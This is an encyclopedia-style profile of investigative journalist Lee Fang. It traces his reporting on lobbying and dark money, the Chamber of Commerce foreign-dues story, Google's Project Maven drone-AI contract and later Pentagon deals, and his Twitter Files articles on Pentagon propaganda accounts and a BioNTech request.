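# Lee Fang: an investigative reporter's path from lobbying and political money to AI

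## Early reporting on lobbying and political money, 2009–2014

Lee Fang (born 1986) is an American investigative journalist who writes about how companies, wealthy donors and interest groups influence public policy. He began as a blogger for the liberal website ThinkProgress, went on to *The Nation* and The Intercept, and has published independently since 2023. Little of his early work concerned AI, but it matters to the public debate on AI because legislators are now deciding what rules AI companies must follow, and those companies hire lobbyists, recruit former officials and pay for political campaigns much as oil companies and insurers did before them. To find out who is paying for an argument about AI policy, people have to look in the same kinds of records that Fang learned to read after 2009.

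The most basic of these is the lobbying disclosure, a public filing in which a lobbyist or lobbying firm names its clients, the issues it works on and the money involved. Federal lobbyists file one with Congress every quarter. The filing shows that a company paid someone to work on a bill, but it need not name the members of Congress the lobbyist met.

The revolving door is the movement of people between public office and jobs with the interests they oversaw or made laws for. The Nation's *Lee Fang* page lists a March 2014 article about David Jolly, who left Representative Bill Young's staff to become a lobbyist and whose clients then won contracts worth millions of dollars through Young. In a piece that The National Memo republished, Fang described a move in the other direction, when Representative Jason Chaffetz, the incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee, hired a lobbyist as staff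 director. The lobbyist's clients included the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives.

Dark money is political spending by groups that don't have to name their donors. Much of it passes through trade associations. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, took in $188 million in 2012. The Center for Public Integrity could trace only $11 million of that, and it could do so because companies such as Dow Chemical had reported their own payments.

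### ThinkProgress, *The Nation* and Republic Report

Fang grew up in Prince George's County, Maryland, a metro ride from Washington, and did a series of internships in the capital. In *The Backstory*, a 2013 interview for the Investigative Fund, he told Ankrom that conservative think tanks there served free catered lunches on almost any day of the week. The lunches made him wonder how much money the conservative movement had and what else it was buying.

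From 2009 to 2011, Fang worked at ThinkProgress, which belonged to the Center for American Progress Action Fund. John Podesta, a former chief of staff to President Bill Clinton, led the Democratic-leaning group. A Politico article by Ben Smith and Kenneth Vogel, reposted in Wichita Liberty's *Center for American Progress starts ideologically driven news organization*, described a staff of 30 writers and researchers whose aims included tripping up Republican candidates. Fang's targets in those years were mostly on the right. In 2012 he became a contributing writer for *The Nation* and a fellow of the Investigative Fund, a nonprofit newsroom later renamed Type Investigations. His subjects included the American Petroleum Institute, the largest American oil lobby. Type Investigations lists his November 2012 report that the institute, whose leaders included a Saudi national, had financed attack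 advertisements with dark money.

Republic Report, a blog about political corruption, was new when it hired the convicted lobbyist Jack Abramoff as a writer in February 2012, according to Clemons (2012), *Corruption Watchdogs Have a Hot New Blogger*, in The Atlantic. Sources disagree about Fang's part in starting it. The Intercept's *Lee Fang* page describes him as a co-founder. Republic Report's *About* page on Fang and Truthout's *Lee Fang* page use nearly the same wording, so all three probably derive from one biography, most likely his own. However, Republic Report's general description of itself lists its editor, the lawyer David Halperin, as co-founder and Fang as a past contributor. An archived author page from 2014, Republic Report's *Lee Fang*, describes him as a former senior investigator for United Republic, the site's first parent group. Fang was evidently working there within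 weeks of the launch, on the parent group's payroll, but it is less certain that he co-founded the site.

United Republic campaigned against big money in politics but had not named its own donors. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Who Funds the Fund Watchers?* describes an exchange in March 2012 in which Fang pressed an employee of the Media Research Center, a conservative group, about its funding. The employee asked who funded Republic Report. Fang would not name a donor but said the group would disclose them soon. On 30 March he wrote on Twitter that the list would appear the following week, but it had not appeared when the Free Beacon published its article.

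By 2014 Fang's Republic Report articles also covered Democrats. That November he wrote about SKDKnickerbocker, a consulting firm that made advertisements for groups supporting Senate Democrats. The firm had reportedly also worked for TransCanada, the company behind the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Senate Democrats were then pushing for a vote on the pipeline.

### Finding and reading documents

Most of Fang's raw material was public and badly filed. He read the annual returns that nonprofit groups send to the tax authorities. Outside organisations had scanned these and put them online, but in such disorder that, Fang told Ankrom, very few reporters took the time to look. He also watched federal agencies and state governments for newly digitised records, sent requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and searched document-sharing sites such as Scribd and SlideShare, where people had uploaded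 lobbyists' proposals and public relations brochures. He used letters from members of Congress to report that Paul Ryan and other opponents of President Barack Obama's health care law had asked for money under it.

Fang also got ideas from other reporters' articles. He would read a story in the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*, work out which record the reporter must have used, find out where to get records of that kind, and try using them to report on a subject of his own.

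Articles made this way tend to include many examples. "The Reverse Revolving Door" describes case after case of people moving between corporations and Congress, and Ankrom asked Fang how so much repetition could work. Fang replied that a mass of evidence persuades readers better than a "fun scene" does, and that other journalists can use the details to pursue their own stories. He said he took great satisfaction in seeing them do so.

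A weakness of this approach is that a tax return or membership form can show that one organisation paid another, but it seldom shows what the recipient did with the money.

### The Koch brothers and *The Machine*

Fang made his name with articles about Charles and David Koch, the billionaire brothers who ran the conglomerate Koch Industries. According to his biography at The Intercept, he was the first to uncover their role in financing the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of Obama's first term. In March 2011 he reported that Wikipedia had banned a public relations firm working for the Kochs for using false accounts to edit articles. A month later, in a story that CBS took up, he accused Koch Industries of manipulating the oil market through contango, which is when oil for later delivery costs more than oil today. A company with storage tanks can then profit by holding oil back.

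By then, Fang was one of many reporters covering the Koch brothers. Politico's Vogel, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Kochs' Influence* (2011), wrote that an "avalanche of bad publicity" had led the brothers to hire a team of publicists. In their April 2011 article, Smith and Vogel called Fang "something of a star on the left". The documentaries *Citizen Koch* and *Merchants of Doubt* used his research.

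*The Machine: A Field Guide to the Resurgent Right* (2013), Fang's first book, describes how conservatives rebuilt the Republican Party after Obama's victory in 2008. Fang told an interviewer that year that he respected grassroots Tea Party activists but disagreed with most of what they believed. The Washington Free Beacon's *Half Baked* attacked the book's chapter on the Kochs, calling its claims questionable and embellished, and complained that Fang minded outside spending less when it came from labour unions. Fang made his own comparison with unions in *The Nation* in March 2014, putting the Kochs' spending in the 2012 election cycle at over $412 million, twice that of the top ten unions combined. His total includes dark money, which is spent by groups that do not name their donors, so part of the figure has to be an estimate of how much came from the Kochs.

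### The Chamber of Commerce report

The story that brought Fang the most scrutiny appeared on ThinkProgress on 5 October 2010, four weeks before the midterm elections. The Chamber of Commerce had promised to spend $75 million on the campaign, mostly to defeat Democrats. As a trade association under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, it could do so without naming its donors, but it could not lawfully use foreign money. *The Chamber and Foreign Contributions* (Novak, 2010), published by FactCheck.org, explains that the law bars foreign nationals, including foreign companies, from spending on American elections directly or indirectly.

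Fang started with payments from abroad to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, described in *Foreign-Funded "US" Chamber of Commerce Running Partisan Attack Ads*, which Truthout reprinted. The Chamber ran "business councils" for particular countries. Foreign companies on the board of the Bahrain council, including the state-owned Bahrain Petroleum Company, each paid at least $10,000 a year. Members of the India council, including the State Bank of India, paid between $7,500 and $15,000 or more. Separate American chambers abroad, known as AmChams, also sent dues to the Chamber. When ThinkProgress asked the Russian AmCham whether it did, a manager replied that the information was closed to the public.

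Fang then traced where the dues went. Under its bylaws, the Bahrain council was an office of the Chamber's 501(c)(6) organisation, and its membership form directed companies to send their money straight to the Chamber. Fang wrote that the same organisation ran the attack advertisements and paid for them from its general account.

Fang reasoned that money is interchangeable, so foreign dues could help the Chamber run its campaign regardless of its internal controls. Citing legal experts he did not name, he concluded that the Chamber was "likely skirting" the ban on foreign money.

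The first part of this was true. Chamber officials agreed that foreign companies paid dues, and their chief lobbyist, Bruce Josten, told the *New York Times* that payments from affiliates abroad, which he put at less than $100,000 in all, went into the general fund. But Fang had no record of a foreign payment going towards an advertisement, and mixing foreign and domestic funds was not in itself illegal. Senator Al Franken, a Democrat, conceded this in the letter he sent on the day the article appeared, asking the Federal Election Commission to investigate. Under a 1992 opinion of the Commission, an organisation with foreign money had to show by a "reasonable accounting method" that it held enough other money to cover its political spending. The Chamber's budget exceeded $200 million, so it could have met that test easily unless its foreign income was many times larger than anyone had shown.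 Fang's point about fungibility did not describe the rule in force, but it is a decent argument for a stricter one, and the *Times*'s editorial page took it seriously, according to The Week's *Obama's foreign-cash allegation*.

Politicians soon repeated the claim without the word "likely". On 7 October Obama told a rally that groups receiving foreign money were "spending huge sums to influence American elections". The Democratic National Committee broadcast an advertisement about "secret foreign money", and the campaign group MoveOn.org stated outright that foreign corporations were paying for part of the $75 million. In *Foreign Money? Really?*, Jackson (2010) wrote for FactCheck.org that the Democrats' claim had "little basis in fact", but that the word "likely" marked Fang's article as speculation. Eric Lichtblau had reported in the *New York Times* on 8 October that ThinkProgress provided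 no evidence of overseas money reaching American campaigns, and that election lawyers of both parties saw little sign of anything improper or even unusual in the dues. In *President Barack Obama says foreign money coming in to the U.S. Chamber*, Farley (2010) rated Obama's statement Half True for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Farley also quoted Dave Levinthal of the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks political money, as calling the matter "unverifiable" because the Chamber did not have to open its books.

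ThinkProgress's publisher, Center for American Progress Action, complained in *How the Chamber Gets its Foreign Money* that the *Times* had looked only at the AmChams and had failed to press the Chamber on direct payments from foreign companies. On 13 October, ThinkProgress published a larger figure of at least $885,000 a year from more than 80 foreign companies. "We've caught them," Fang told the International Business Times, adding that the evidence came from the Chamber's own fundraising documents and that the Chamber refused to name the funders of its advertisements. According to Talking Points Memo's *ThinkProgress: Chamber Gets At Least $885K From Foreign Corporations*, ThinkProgress had calculated the total from the councils' published member lists and the published dues for each level of membership. The figure was therefore based on listed dues, not records of payments received. A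 Chamber spokesman replied that the councils' money was "restricted" to the councils' own use, but offered no accounts to prove it. Jackson added the new figure to his article and noted that there was still no proof of any link to the advertisements.

In February 2011, hackers released thousands of emails from HBGary Federal, a security contractor, and ThinkProgress found in them a plan to target critics of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. In a 2013 article for Type Investigations, Fang wrote that the Chamber's law firm, Hunton & Williams, had sought help from Palantir, a data-analysis company with early CIA funding, after a run of bad publicity that included his own report. Palantir brought in HBGary Federal and another contractor, Berico Technologies. The three companies proposed to pass a forged document to a group critical of the Chamber and then expose it as a fake, to invent an insider,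 and to break into opponents' computers with malicious software.

The emails implicate the contractors and the lawyers more clearly than the Chamber. Johnson (2011), in *ChamberLeaks Timeline*, a day-by-day account for ThinkProgress, says the law firm was still refusing to pay anything on 3 February 2011 because it had not yet won the Chamber's agreement. The price was also unsettled. Fang wrote of a demand for $2 million a month, but in November 2010 the contractors had quoted the lawyers $200,000 for the first month and $2 million in total for the next six. The contractors never carried out the plan. Fang continued to cover companies that sell technology to soldiers and spies, and The Intercept hired him in February 2015 to cover political corruption, with special attention to military and intelligence contracting.

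## Google's military AI contract and the years at The Intercept, 2015–2019

At The Intercept, Fang worked from the San Francisco office of its parent company, First Look Media. The editor who announced his hiring in The Intercept (2015) had worked with him at *The Nation* and expected him to cover energy and financial regulation as well as military contractors.

In March 2018 Fang shared the Izzy Award with Sharon Lerner, Dahr Jamail and Todd Miller. The Park Center for Independent Media at Ithaca College gives the prize in memory of the dissident journalist I. F. Stone. The college's announcement, Maley's *Izzy Award to be Shared by Investigative Journalists Lee Fang, Sharon Lerner* (2018), credits Fang with 100 investigative pieces in 2017. They covered lobbyists in the Trump administration, corporate donations to civil rights groups and, in the article the judges admired most, a corporate-funded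 libertarian network that was trying to reshape Latin American politics. His reporting on Google had begun only a week before the announcement and was not part of the award.

### A subcontract for drone footage

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted machine learning to screen the footage first. People label the objects in a large set of images, a program learns from the labels to find similar objects in new footage, and an analyst then reviews what the program has marked. The idea had started with a modest demonstration. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, a Pentagon official paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular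 object appeared. This impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, and he approved the project.

Google joined the project in September 2017 without telling the public. Two articles disclosed its role on 6 March 2018. Conger and Cameron published the first, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, on the technology site Gizmodo. They had learned that Google employees were arguing about the project after someone described it on an internal mailing list the previous week. Fang published *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) later that day and credited Gizmodo with the first report.

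Fang's main addition was that Google was working through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Northern Virginia, so anyone who searched federal contract awards for Google's name would probably have missed the contract. He was also blunter than Gizmodo about the purpose, writing that Google's team was helping analysts interpret images from the military's 1,100 drones "to better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State".

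Google confirmed the work the same day. Its spokesperson told Vanian (2018), in *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*, that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". The company described its part as a pilot project that gave the Pentagon access to TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data.

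Google's software was "non-offensive" only in the narrow sense that it did not fire weapons. An analyst might still use the objects it marked, such as trucks, to choose targets. Fang pointed out that the Pentagon had already announced that analysts used Maven for drone strikes on the Islamic State in 2017. But those strikes may not have involved Google's software. According to an internal schedule that Fang obtained later, Air Force analysts were to become the primary testers of Google's technology only in June 2018.

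### The protest and the $9 million figure

*Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), which draws on interviews with 32 current and former employees, reports that several senior engineers had objected to Maven before most of their colleagues knew about it. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones then drew attention to the project in an internal blog post, as colleagues recalled in a *New York Times Magazine* passage that the AI Now Institute reproduced. A group of employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract. Organisers made sure someone asked about Maven at every weekly staff meeting and kept count of the people who resigned over it. One was Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have supported later stages of the project.

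The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported on it in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, published in the *New York Times* on 4 April. The count later passed 4,000.

Management tried to calm employees. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told a town hall meeting in April that she was sorry the company had signed the contract without ethical guidelines. Fortune (2018), citing the trade publication Defense One, reported that she promised Google would take on no more work of this kind until it had written such guidelines. Greene also told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, according to the *New York Times*.

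### The leaked emails

On 31 May 2018 Fang published *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow*. He had obtained an email chain from September 2017, when Google had just won the contract. Its participants included Aileen Black and Scott Frohman of the defence sales team, communications staff, and Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud.

Black wrote, "Total deal $25-$30M, $15M to Google over the next 18 months," and added that as the programme grew, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". WinBuzzer (2018) mistakenly attributed the first quotation to Li.

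Google's own sales staff had therefore put the contract at $15 million, two-thirds more than Greene's figure. Gizmodo also obtained internal emails, which included the same $15 million figure, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Google did not explain the difference.

The $250 million is harder to interpret. Fang took it as the annual revenue that Google expected from military drone work, but Black's sentence could equally describe what the Pentagon planned to spend on the whole programme, with Google receiving a share. In the sentence before, she had distinguished the total from Google's share, which was to be between 50 and 60 per cent. The same share of $250 million would be $125–150 million a year. Google's initial $15 million, spread over 18 months, comes to $10 million a year, so even on the lower estimate Black expected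 growth of more than tenfold. The Pentagon put another $100 million into Maven in the month after the contract became public, though that money was also for the whole programme.

Black also valued the deal because Maven was, she wrote, "directly related" to a memo of 13 September about moving the Defense Department "aggressively to the cloud". The memo was not among the leaked emails, but Fang inferred that it concerned the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a ten-year, $10 billion cloud computing contract that the Pentagon had announced the day before. Google had expressed interest in JEDI, for which it would compete with companies such as Amazon. Black added that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's cloud security certification, which she called "priceless". This is stronger evidence that Google saw Maven as a way into military business than the $250 million is,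 because the certification is useful for other contracts whether or not Maven grows.

In the passages Fang published, Li worried about how the work would look but did not object to the work itself. She warned that the contract would be "red meat to the media to find all ways to damage Google", and said she did not know what would happen if reporters took up the theme that Google was secretly building AI weapons. She and Greene had been promoting "Humanistic AI" for businesses, and she wanted to protect that image. The *New York Times* had quoted her email a day before Fang did, as Pressman (2018) noted in *Controversial Google Military AI Contract Fuels AI Regulation Debate*.

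Black's messages were mixed on secrecy. She told colleagues that Google's terms with ECS Federal ruled out press releases without mutual consent, and that the Defense Department would not mention Google without the company's approval. But she argued for an announcement, because the news "will eventually get out" and it would be better to release it "on our terms". She was also worried about the Freedom of Information Act, and in another email that month, which The Intercept (2019) quoted, she wrote of "the need to keep Google under the radar".

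The Intercept filed a Freedom of Information Act request for documents on Google's part in Project Maven. The Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld all of them. In a December 2018 memo, it classed them as "critical infrastructure security information", a category that the law defines mostly by examples such as explosives, hazardous chemicals and pipelines. Fang had built his earlier career on public records, but there were hardly any for Maven, and the public learned about Google's expectations from leaks.

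Fang also obtained an internal timeline of the project, which got less attention than the money. In October 2017, Google engineers visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would use their product. They were improving its user interface with the military's help and considering how to handle "more challenging use-cases" than detecting, classifying and tracking objects. The work went well beyond giving a customer access to free software, which is how Google had described the pilot in March.

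Jane Hynes, a Google Cloud spokesperson, would not discuss the emails. She repeated a statement Google had given the *New York Times* that week, which said the company's forthcoming AI principles ruled out using AI in weaponry.

### Why Google gave up the contract

On the morning of 1 June, the day after Fang's article, Greene told the cloud division that Google would let the contract run out in March 2019. "And there will be no follow-on to Maven," she said, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), a Bloomberg report. At least a dozen employees had resigned by then. Gizmodo broke the news of the meeting. According to its account, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), Greene said that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that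 Google had sought the contract when it was pursuing military work more aggressively.

Google had been moving in this direction for weeks before the leak, so the dates don't show that the leak was responsible. Staff began to revolt before any journalist had written about Maven. Google promised ethical principles in April, seven weeks before Fang published the emails, and had also said before he published that the principles would exclude weaponry. In accounts of the 1 June meeting, Greene blamed the backlash in general.

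Pichai later played down the revolt as well. "We don't run the company by referendum," he told a *New York Times* conference, adding that he had listened to the people who actually build AI. But a Google employee who had organised against Maven wrote in The Nation (2025) that workers had used their power to force the company to drop the contract. Both had reasons to tell it that way, since Pichai would not have wanted to encourage another petition and the organiser was trying to recruit colleagues for one.

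The organiser's version fits the order of events better. If nobody at Google had objected, the articles of March 2018 would have embarrassed the company for a week or two, and Amazon was already working openly for the military without apology. Google gave way because people it needed were leaving and thousands more had signed a protest. Reporters carried the argument outside the company, where more than 700 academics joined it with their own letter. Fang's contribution was to undermine management's claim that the contract was too small to matter, one of its better arguments. He probably made the decision harder to avoid, but there is little to suggest that he caused it.

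### What happened to the work

Google's concession was limited from the start. On the day of Greene's announcement, The Intercept reported that the company had not promised to turn down other military AI contracts. In the principles it published that June, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons but left room for other military work.

The Intercept (2019) continued its coverage of Maven the following February, describing the people who had labelled the images. Soon after signing the contract, Google had sent overhead imagery to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, which divides large jobs into tiny tasks and offers them online to workers around the world. Sites of this kind pay as little as $1 an hour. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers had not known that the client was Google or that the images were for the military. He said this was normal,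 since most customers chose to stay anonymous. The workers drawing boxes around buildings therefore had no opportunity to object to Maven, unlike the Google engineers who had found out about it.

On 1 March The Intercept (2019) published an email from Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs. Walker repeated that Google would not renew the contract, but wrote that another technology company would take over the work and use "off-the-shelf Google Cloud Platform" for some of it. He said this meant basic computing, not Google's AI services. He did not name the company or explain what Google would be paid. According to Kraus's summary of Manson's book, Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and the Maven team kept using them afterwards with a different company maintaining them. This stopped only in early 2020, when Apple bought that company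 and ended its Maven work.

A week after the Walker email, Fang wrote about another Maven contractor in *Defense Tech Startup Founded by Trump's Most Prominent Silicon Valley Supporters Wins* (2019). The start-up was Anduril Industries, which Palmer Luckey had founded in 2017 after selling his virtual reality company to Facebook. Fang had seen documents showing that Anduril began working on Maven in 2018. Its product, Lattice, combines data from drones and ground sensors into a three-dimensional view of the terrain and can pick out potential targets for soldiers. Neither Anduril nor the Pentagon replied to his questions.

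In this article Fang used his earlier reporting methods to investigate an AI company. He found in lobbying disclosures that Anduril had paid $290,000 in 2018 to Invariant, the firm of the Democratic fundraiser Heather Podesta, partly to educate lawmakers about AI and autonomous systems in the military. Luckey had given $100,000 to Donald Trump's inauguration and more than $670,000 to Republican congressional campaign funds over two years. Anduril's new head of strategy, Christian Brose, came from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees defence spending. Its head of corporate and government affairs, Matthew Steckman, had been at Palantir in 2011 and had helped lead the plan against critics of the Chamber of Commerce.

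Luckey and his co-founder Trae Stephens had criticised Google in the *Washington Post* for abandoning Maven, without mentioning that Anduril was starting its own work on the programme. Fang reported on Anduril in at least as much detail as he had on Google. But Luckey was proud to work for the military and was hiring engineers who knew that, so exposure alone gave critics little leverage over the company.

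Google, meanwhile, had invested in firms doing similar work. In July The Intercept (2019) reported on Gradient Ventures, a fund Google launched in 2017 to invest in young AI companies. One company it backed, Cogniac, supplied image-processing software to the US Army for battlefield drone footage and to an Arizona sheriff monitoring the Mexican border. Another, CAPE Productions, sold software for police drones. The company said its software had contributed to 21 arrests in Chula Vista, California, where officers used it to respond to emergency calls.

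Google employees who spoke anonymously thought the fund was a way around the company's promise to vet and disclose such work. According to internal emails they shared, Gradient's companies were promised access to "vast swaths" of Google's training data and help from its senior engineers. Google's spokesperson described a more limited arrangement, with minority investments of $1–10 million, routine access to public data tools, and no Google engineer currently at Cogniac. The spokesperson also said that Gradient followed Google's AI principles, which may well have been true, since the principles did not forbid military work as such. The employees had a stronger case on disclosure, because a company that invests through a fund can benefit from a military product without having to defend it to its own staff.

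### Google's return to classified military work

Google removed the pledge on weapons from its public principles in February 2025. In late April 2026 it confirmed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use Gemini, its family of general-purpose AI models, on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", as The Next Web reported. The agreement is much broader than the Maven contract, which covered only finding objects in drone footage. Google's staff cannot see how the Pentagon uses Gemini on those networks.

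According to Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), the agreement states that the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not legally bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, said that Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that blocked lawful government uses. He thought the terms were more permissive than OpenAI's, though OpenAI had published only part of its contract.

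Google still had some ethical reservations about weapons work. In February it had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms. Tom's Hardware reported that the company officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review.

More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse the classified deal, and Google confirmed the deal the next day. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, compared with more than 4,000 in 2018. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, publicly called the agreement "shameful". Management told staff it was proud to work with the military.

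Refusing had also become riskier. When Anthropic, a rival AI company, would not accept similar terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to the Pentagon's language, so Google could point out that other companies had done the same. Protest still had some effect at OpenAI. After resistance from staff and a customer boycott, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

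Laura Nolan, the engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power across the industry. She also thought that Google had learned from 2018. It had closed its internal social network and many of the mailing lists that employees had once used to organise. A DeepMind researcher who asked for anonymity said that many colleagues did not know about the contract because management had never clearly told them. The researcher hoped to use what little leverage remained to get the company to be more open about such deals.

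## The Twitter Files and the move to Substack, 2020–2023

Fang's Project Maven reporting had relied on emails leaked by someone inside Google. In December 2022, he read Twitter's internal correspondence with the permission of Elon Musk, who had bought the company that October and was letting a small group of writers see its records. The reports they published between December 2022 and March 2023 became known as the Twitter Files.

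Musk said the aim of the Twitter Files was to "surface anything bad Twitter has done in the past". He gave the first documents to the journalists Matt Taibbi and Bari Weiss. Others joined later, including the author Michael Shellenberger and the journalist David Zweig. Most of the early instalments dealt with American conservatives' complaints about the company. They covered its decision to block a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop, its methods of making some accounts less visible, and its suspension of Donald Trump. Fang's first contribution, the eighth instalment, was about the US military.

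The writers worked on different terms. Taibbi said he had accepted conditions but did not disclose them. Weiss said her only condition was that the material appear on Twitter first. Fang said he had not agreed to any conditions on how he used the documents, though he too posted his findings in a Twitter thread before the full article came out.

The Intercept published that article, "Twitter Aided the Pentagon in Its Covert Online Propaganda Campaign", on 20 December. *How Twitter Aided the Pentagon's Covert Online Propaganda Campaign*, the version Fang later republished, explains how his access worked. For three days he could request anything he liked, but an attorney ran the searches for him, so he warned that the results might be incomplete. He saw emails and records from the internal tools that staff used to manage accounts, some of them dating from after Musk's takeover.

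### The Pentagon's accounts

On 26 July 2017, Nathaniel Kahler, an official working with US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American military operations in the Middle East, emailed Twitter's public policy team. He asked the company to verify one account and "whitelist" a group of Arabic-language accounts that "we use to amplify certain messages". Some of these no longer appeared under hashtags, and Kahler suspected Twitter had mistaken them for bots. His spreadsheet listed 52 accounts, and he wanted Twitter to deal with six of them first.

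Kahler's guess was about right. Twitter had expanded its system for detecting abuse, partly to catch the Islamic State and similar groups. A former employee who had worked on the request told Fang that the system was flagging the military's accounts as spam because they interacted so often with extremists.

Members of Twitter's site integrity team attached an exemption tag to the accounts the same day. An engineer who examined the tag said it gave the accounts the privileges of verification without the blue check mark. It protected them from automated systems that could suspend them or reduce their reach, and other users could not see that they were protected.

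One of the six priority accounts, @yemencurrent, announced American drone strikes in Yemen and stressed that the strikes were accurate and killed terrorists, not civilians. Others promoted US-backed militias in Syria or criticised Iran to an Iraqi audience. Another discussed legal issues in Kuwait.

Kahler had promised that every account would identify itself as belonging to the US government. Fang checked old copies of their profiles in the Internet Archive and found that several had disclosed this at first but stopped after Twitter whitelisted them. The account @althughur replaced its CENTCOM affiliation with an Arabic phrase meaning "Euphrates pulse". Another, @mktashif, began calling itself an unbiased source and changed its photograph to one that the Stanford Internet Observatory identified as an AI-generated face.

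The Stanford researchers had described a large network of such accounts in August 2022 but could not definitively tie it to CENTCOM. Because @mktashif was also on Kahler's spreadsheet, Fang could show that at least one of the accounts came from the Pentagon. This was his most solid new finding, and it depended on the spreadsheet, which nobody outside Twitter and the military could have obtained by ordinary means.

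Twitter's public policy against coordinated manipulation by government agencies made no exception for the United States. The company announced in 2018 that it had suspended accounts linked to Russian government propaganda, and in 2020 that it had removed almost 1,000 accounts tied to the Thai military. That year, its spokesperson Nick Pickles told the House Intelligence Committee that Twitter was working aggressively to shut down such manipulation.

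In May 2020 Lisa Roman, a Twitter vice president, sent a Pentagon lawyer a list of military accounts that the Pentagon had disclosed and another of accounts that Twitter had found itself. She wrote that those on the second list "may violate our Rules". That summer the Pentagon's lawyers invited Twitter and Facebook executives to classified briefings. Jim Baker, Twitter's deputy general counsel, wrote that the military appeared to have used "poor tradecraft" and speculated that it might ask for a slow shutdown that would not expose its operations. Many of the accounts stayed up for at least another year. Twitter suspended a large number in May 2022, but some were still active and whitelisted when Fang examined the records that December.

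The technology blog Techdirt had called the earlier instalments "worse than useless", but its article *Finally! An Interesting Twitter Files That Appears To Reveal Sketchy Government Behavior* accepted that Fang had found a real story. It objected to his claim that Twitter had "aided" a covert campaign. The accounts were openly labelled when Twitter whitelisted them. Techdirt thought Twitter's mistake was having no rule to cancel the exemption, or at least prompt a human review, when an account changed its description.

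The objection is right about 2017, and Fang's reporting supports it. The former employee told him that the Pentagon's later conduct was "definitely not in line with what they had presented to us". The objection is less convincing from 2020 onwards, when senior Twitter staff knew that the military was running accounts without disclosing its role. Responsible Statecraft (2022), a foreign policy magazine, also took the emails as evidence that executives had known the accounts were still operating. But Twitter may have been trying to negotiate their removal. Yoel Roth, its head of trust and safety, wrote that the Pentagon had told Facebook it wanted to help remove the activity but would discuss details only in a classified setting. Fang had no record of what anyone said there.

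The propaganda probably persuaded few people. Lawfare, a website about national security law, reported that the network Stanford had described attracted almost no engagement. The Pentagon had ordered a review of its online influence operations by September 2022, three months before Fang's article.

Kahler's list covered only part of the military's activity. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* describes a separate effort, from spring 2020 to mid-2021, in which fake accounts spread fear of Chinese vaccines in Southeast Asia, Central Asia and the Middle East. The military was running these new accounts in the same months that its lawyers were discussing old ones with Facebook and Twitter. X, formerly Twitter, removed the profiles after Reuters asked about them.

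### BioNTech and the vaccine campaigners

Fang's second article from the files, *Covid-19 Drugmakers Pressured Twitter to Censor Activists Pushing for Generic Vaccine*, appeared in The Intercept on 16 January 2023. It covered a campaign to make drug companies share their vaccine patents and technology so that poorer countries could produce generic versions. In December 2020, just before a planned day of online protest, a spokesperson for the German vaccine maker BioNTech asked Twitter for help. Nina Morschhaeuser, a Twitter lobbyist in Europe, passed the request on and asked colleagues to watch the campaign's hashtags and the accounts of BioNTech, Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca.

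Fang acknowledged that the emails do not show that Twitter did what BioNTech wanted. Su Fern Teo of Twitter's safety team looked at the campaign, found nothing that broke the rules and asked for examples. A German spokesperson for the company then offered links to some possible violations. Two were tweets by Terry Brough, a 74-year-old retired bricklayer from near Liverpool, who had called on drug company executives to share vaccine technology with poor countries.

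It is also doubtful that BioNTech asked for what Fang said it did. He wrote that the company wanted Twitter to "hide" activists' tweets aimed at its account for two days. The German Council for Public Relations, which sets standards for the profession, investigated after a complaint. Its *DRPR Procedure 05/2023* (2023) states that BioNTech asked Twitter to hide the company's own account for two days so that nobody could comment on it. BioNTech defended this to the council as a security measure.

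The council's version is more likely to be right, because it cites the wording of the request and BioNTech answered it in detail. On this reading, Morschhaeuser's instruction to monitor hashtags went further than anything BioNTech had asked for, and "censor activists" is too strong a description of the request, because a company that hides its own account makes itself harder to criticise but doesn't stop its critics from posting. The headline's plural is also misleading, because Fang quoted no request to Twitter from Pfizer, Moderna or AstraZeneca.

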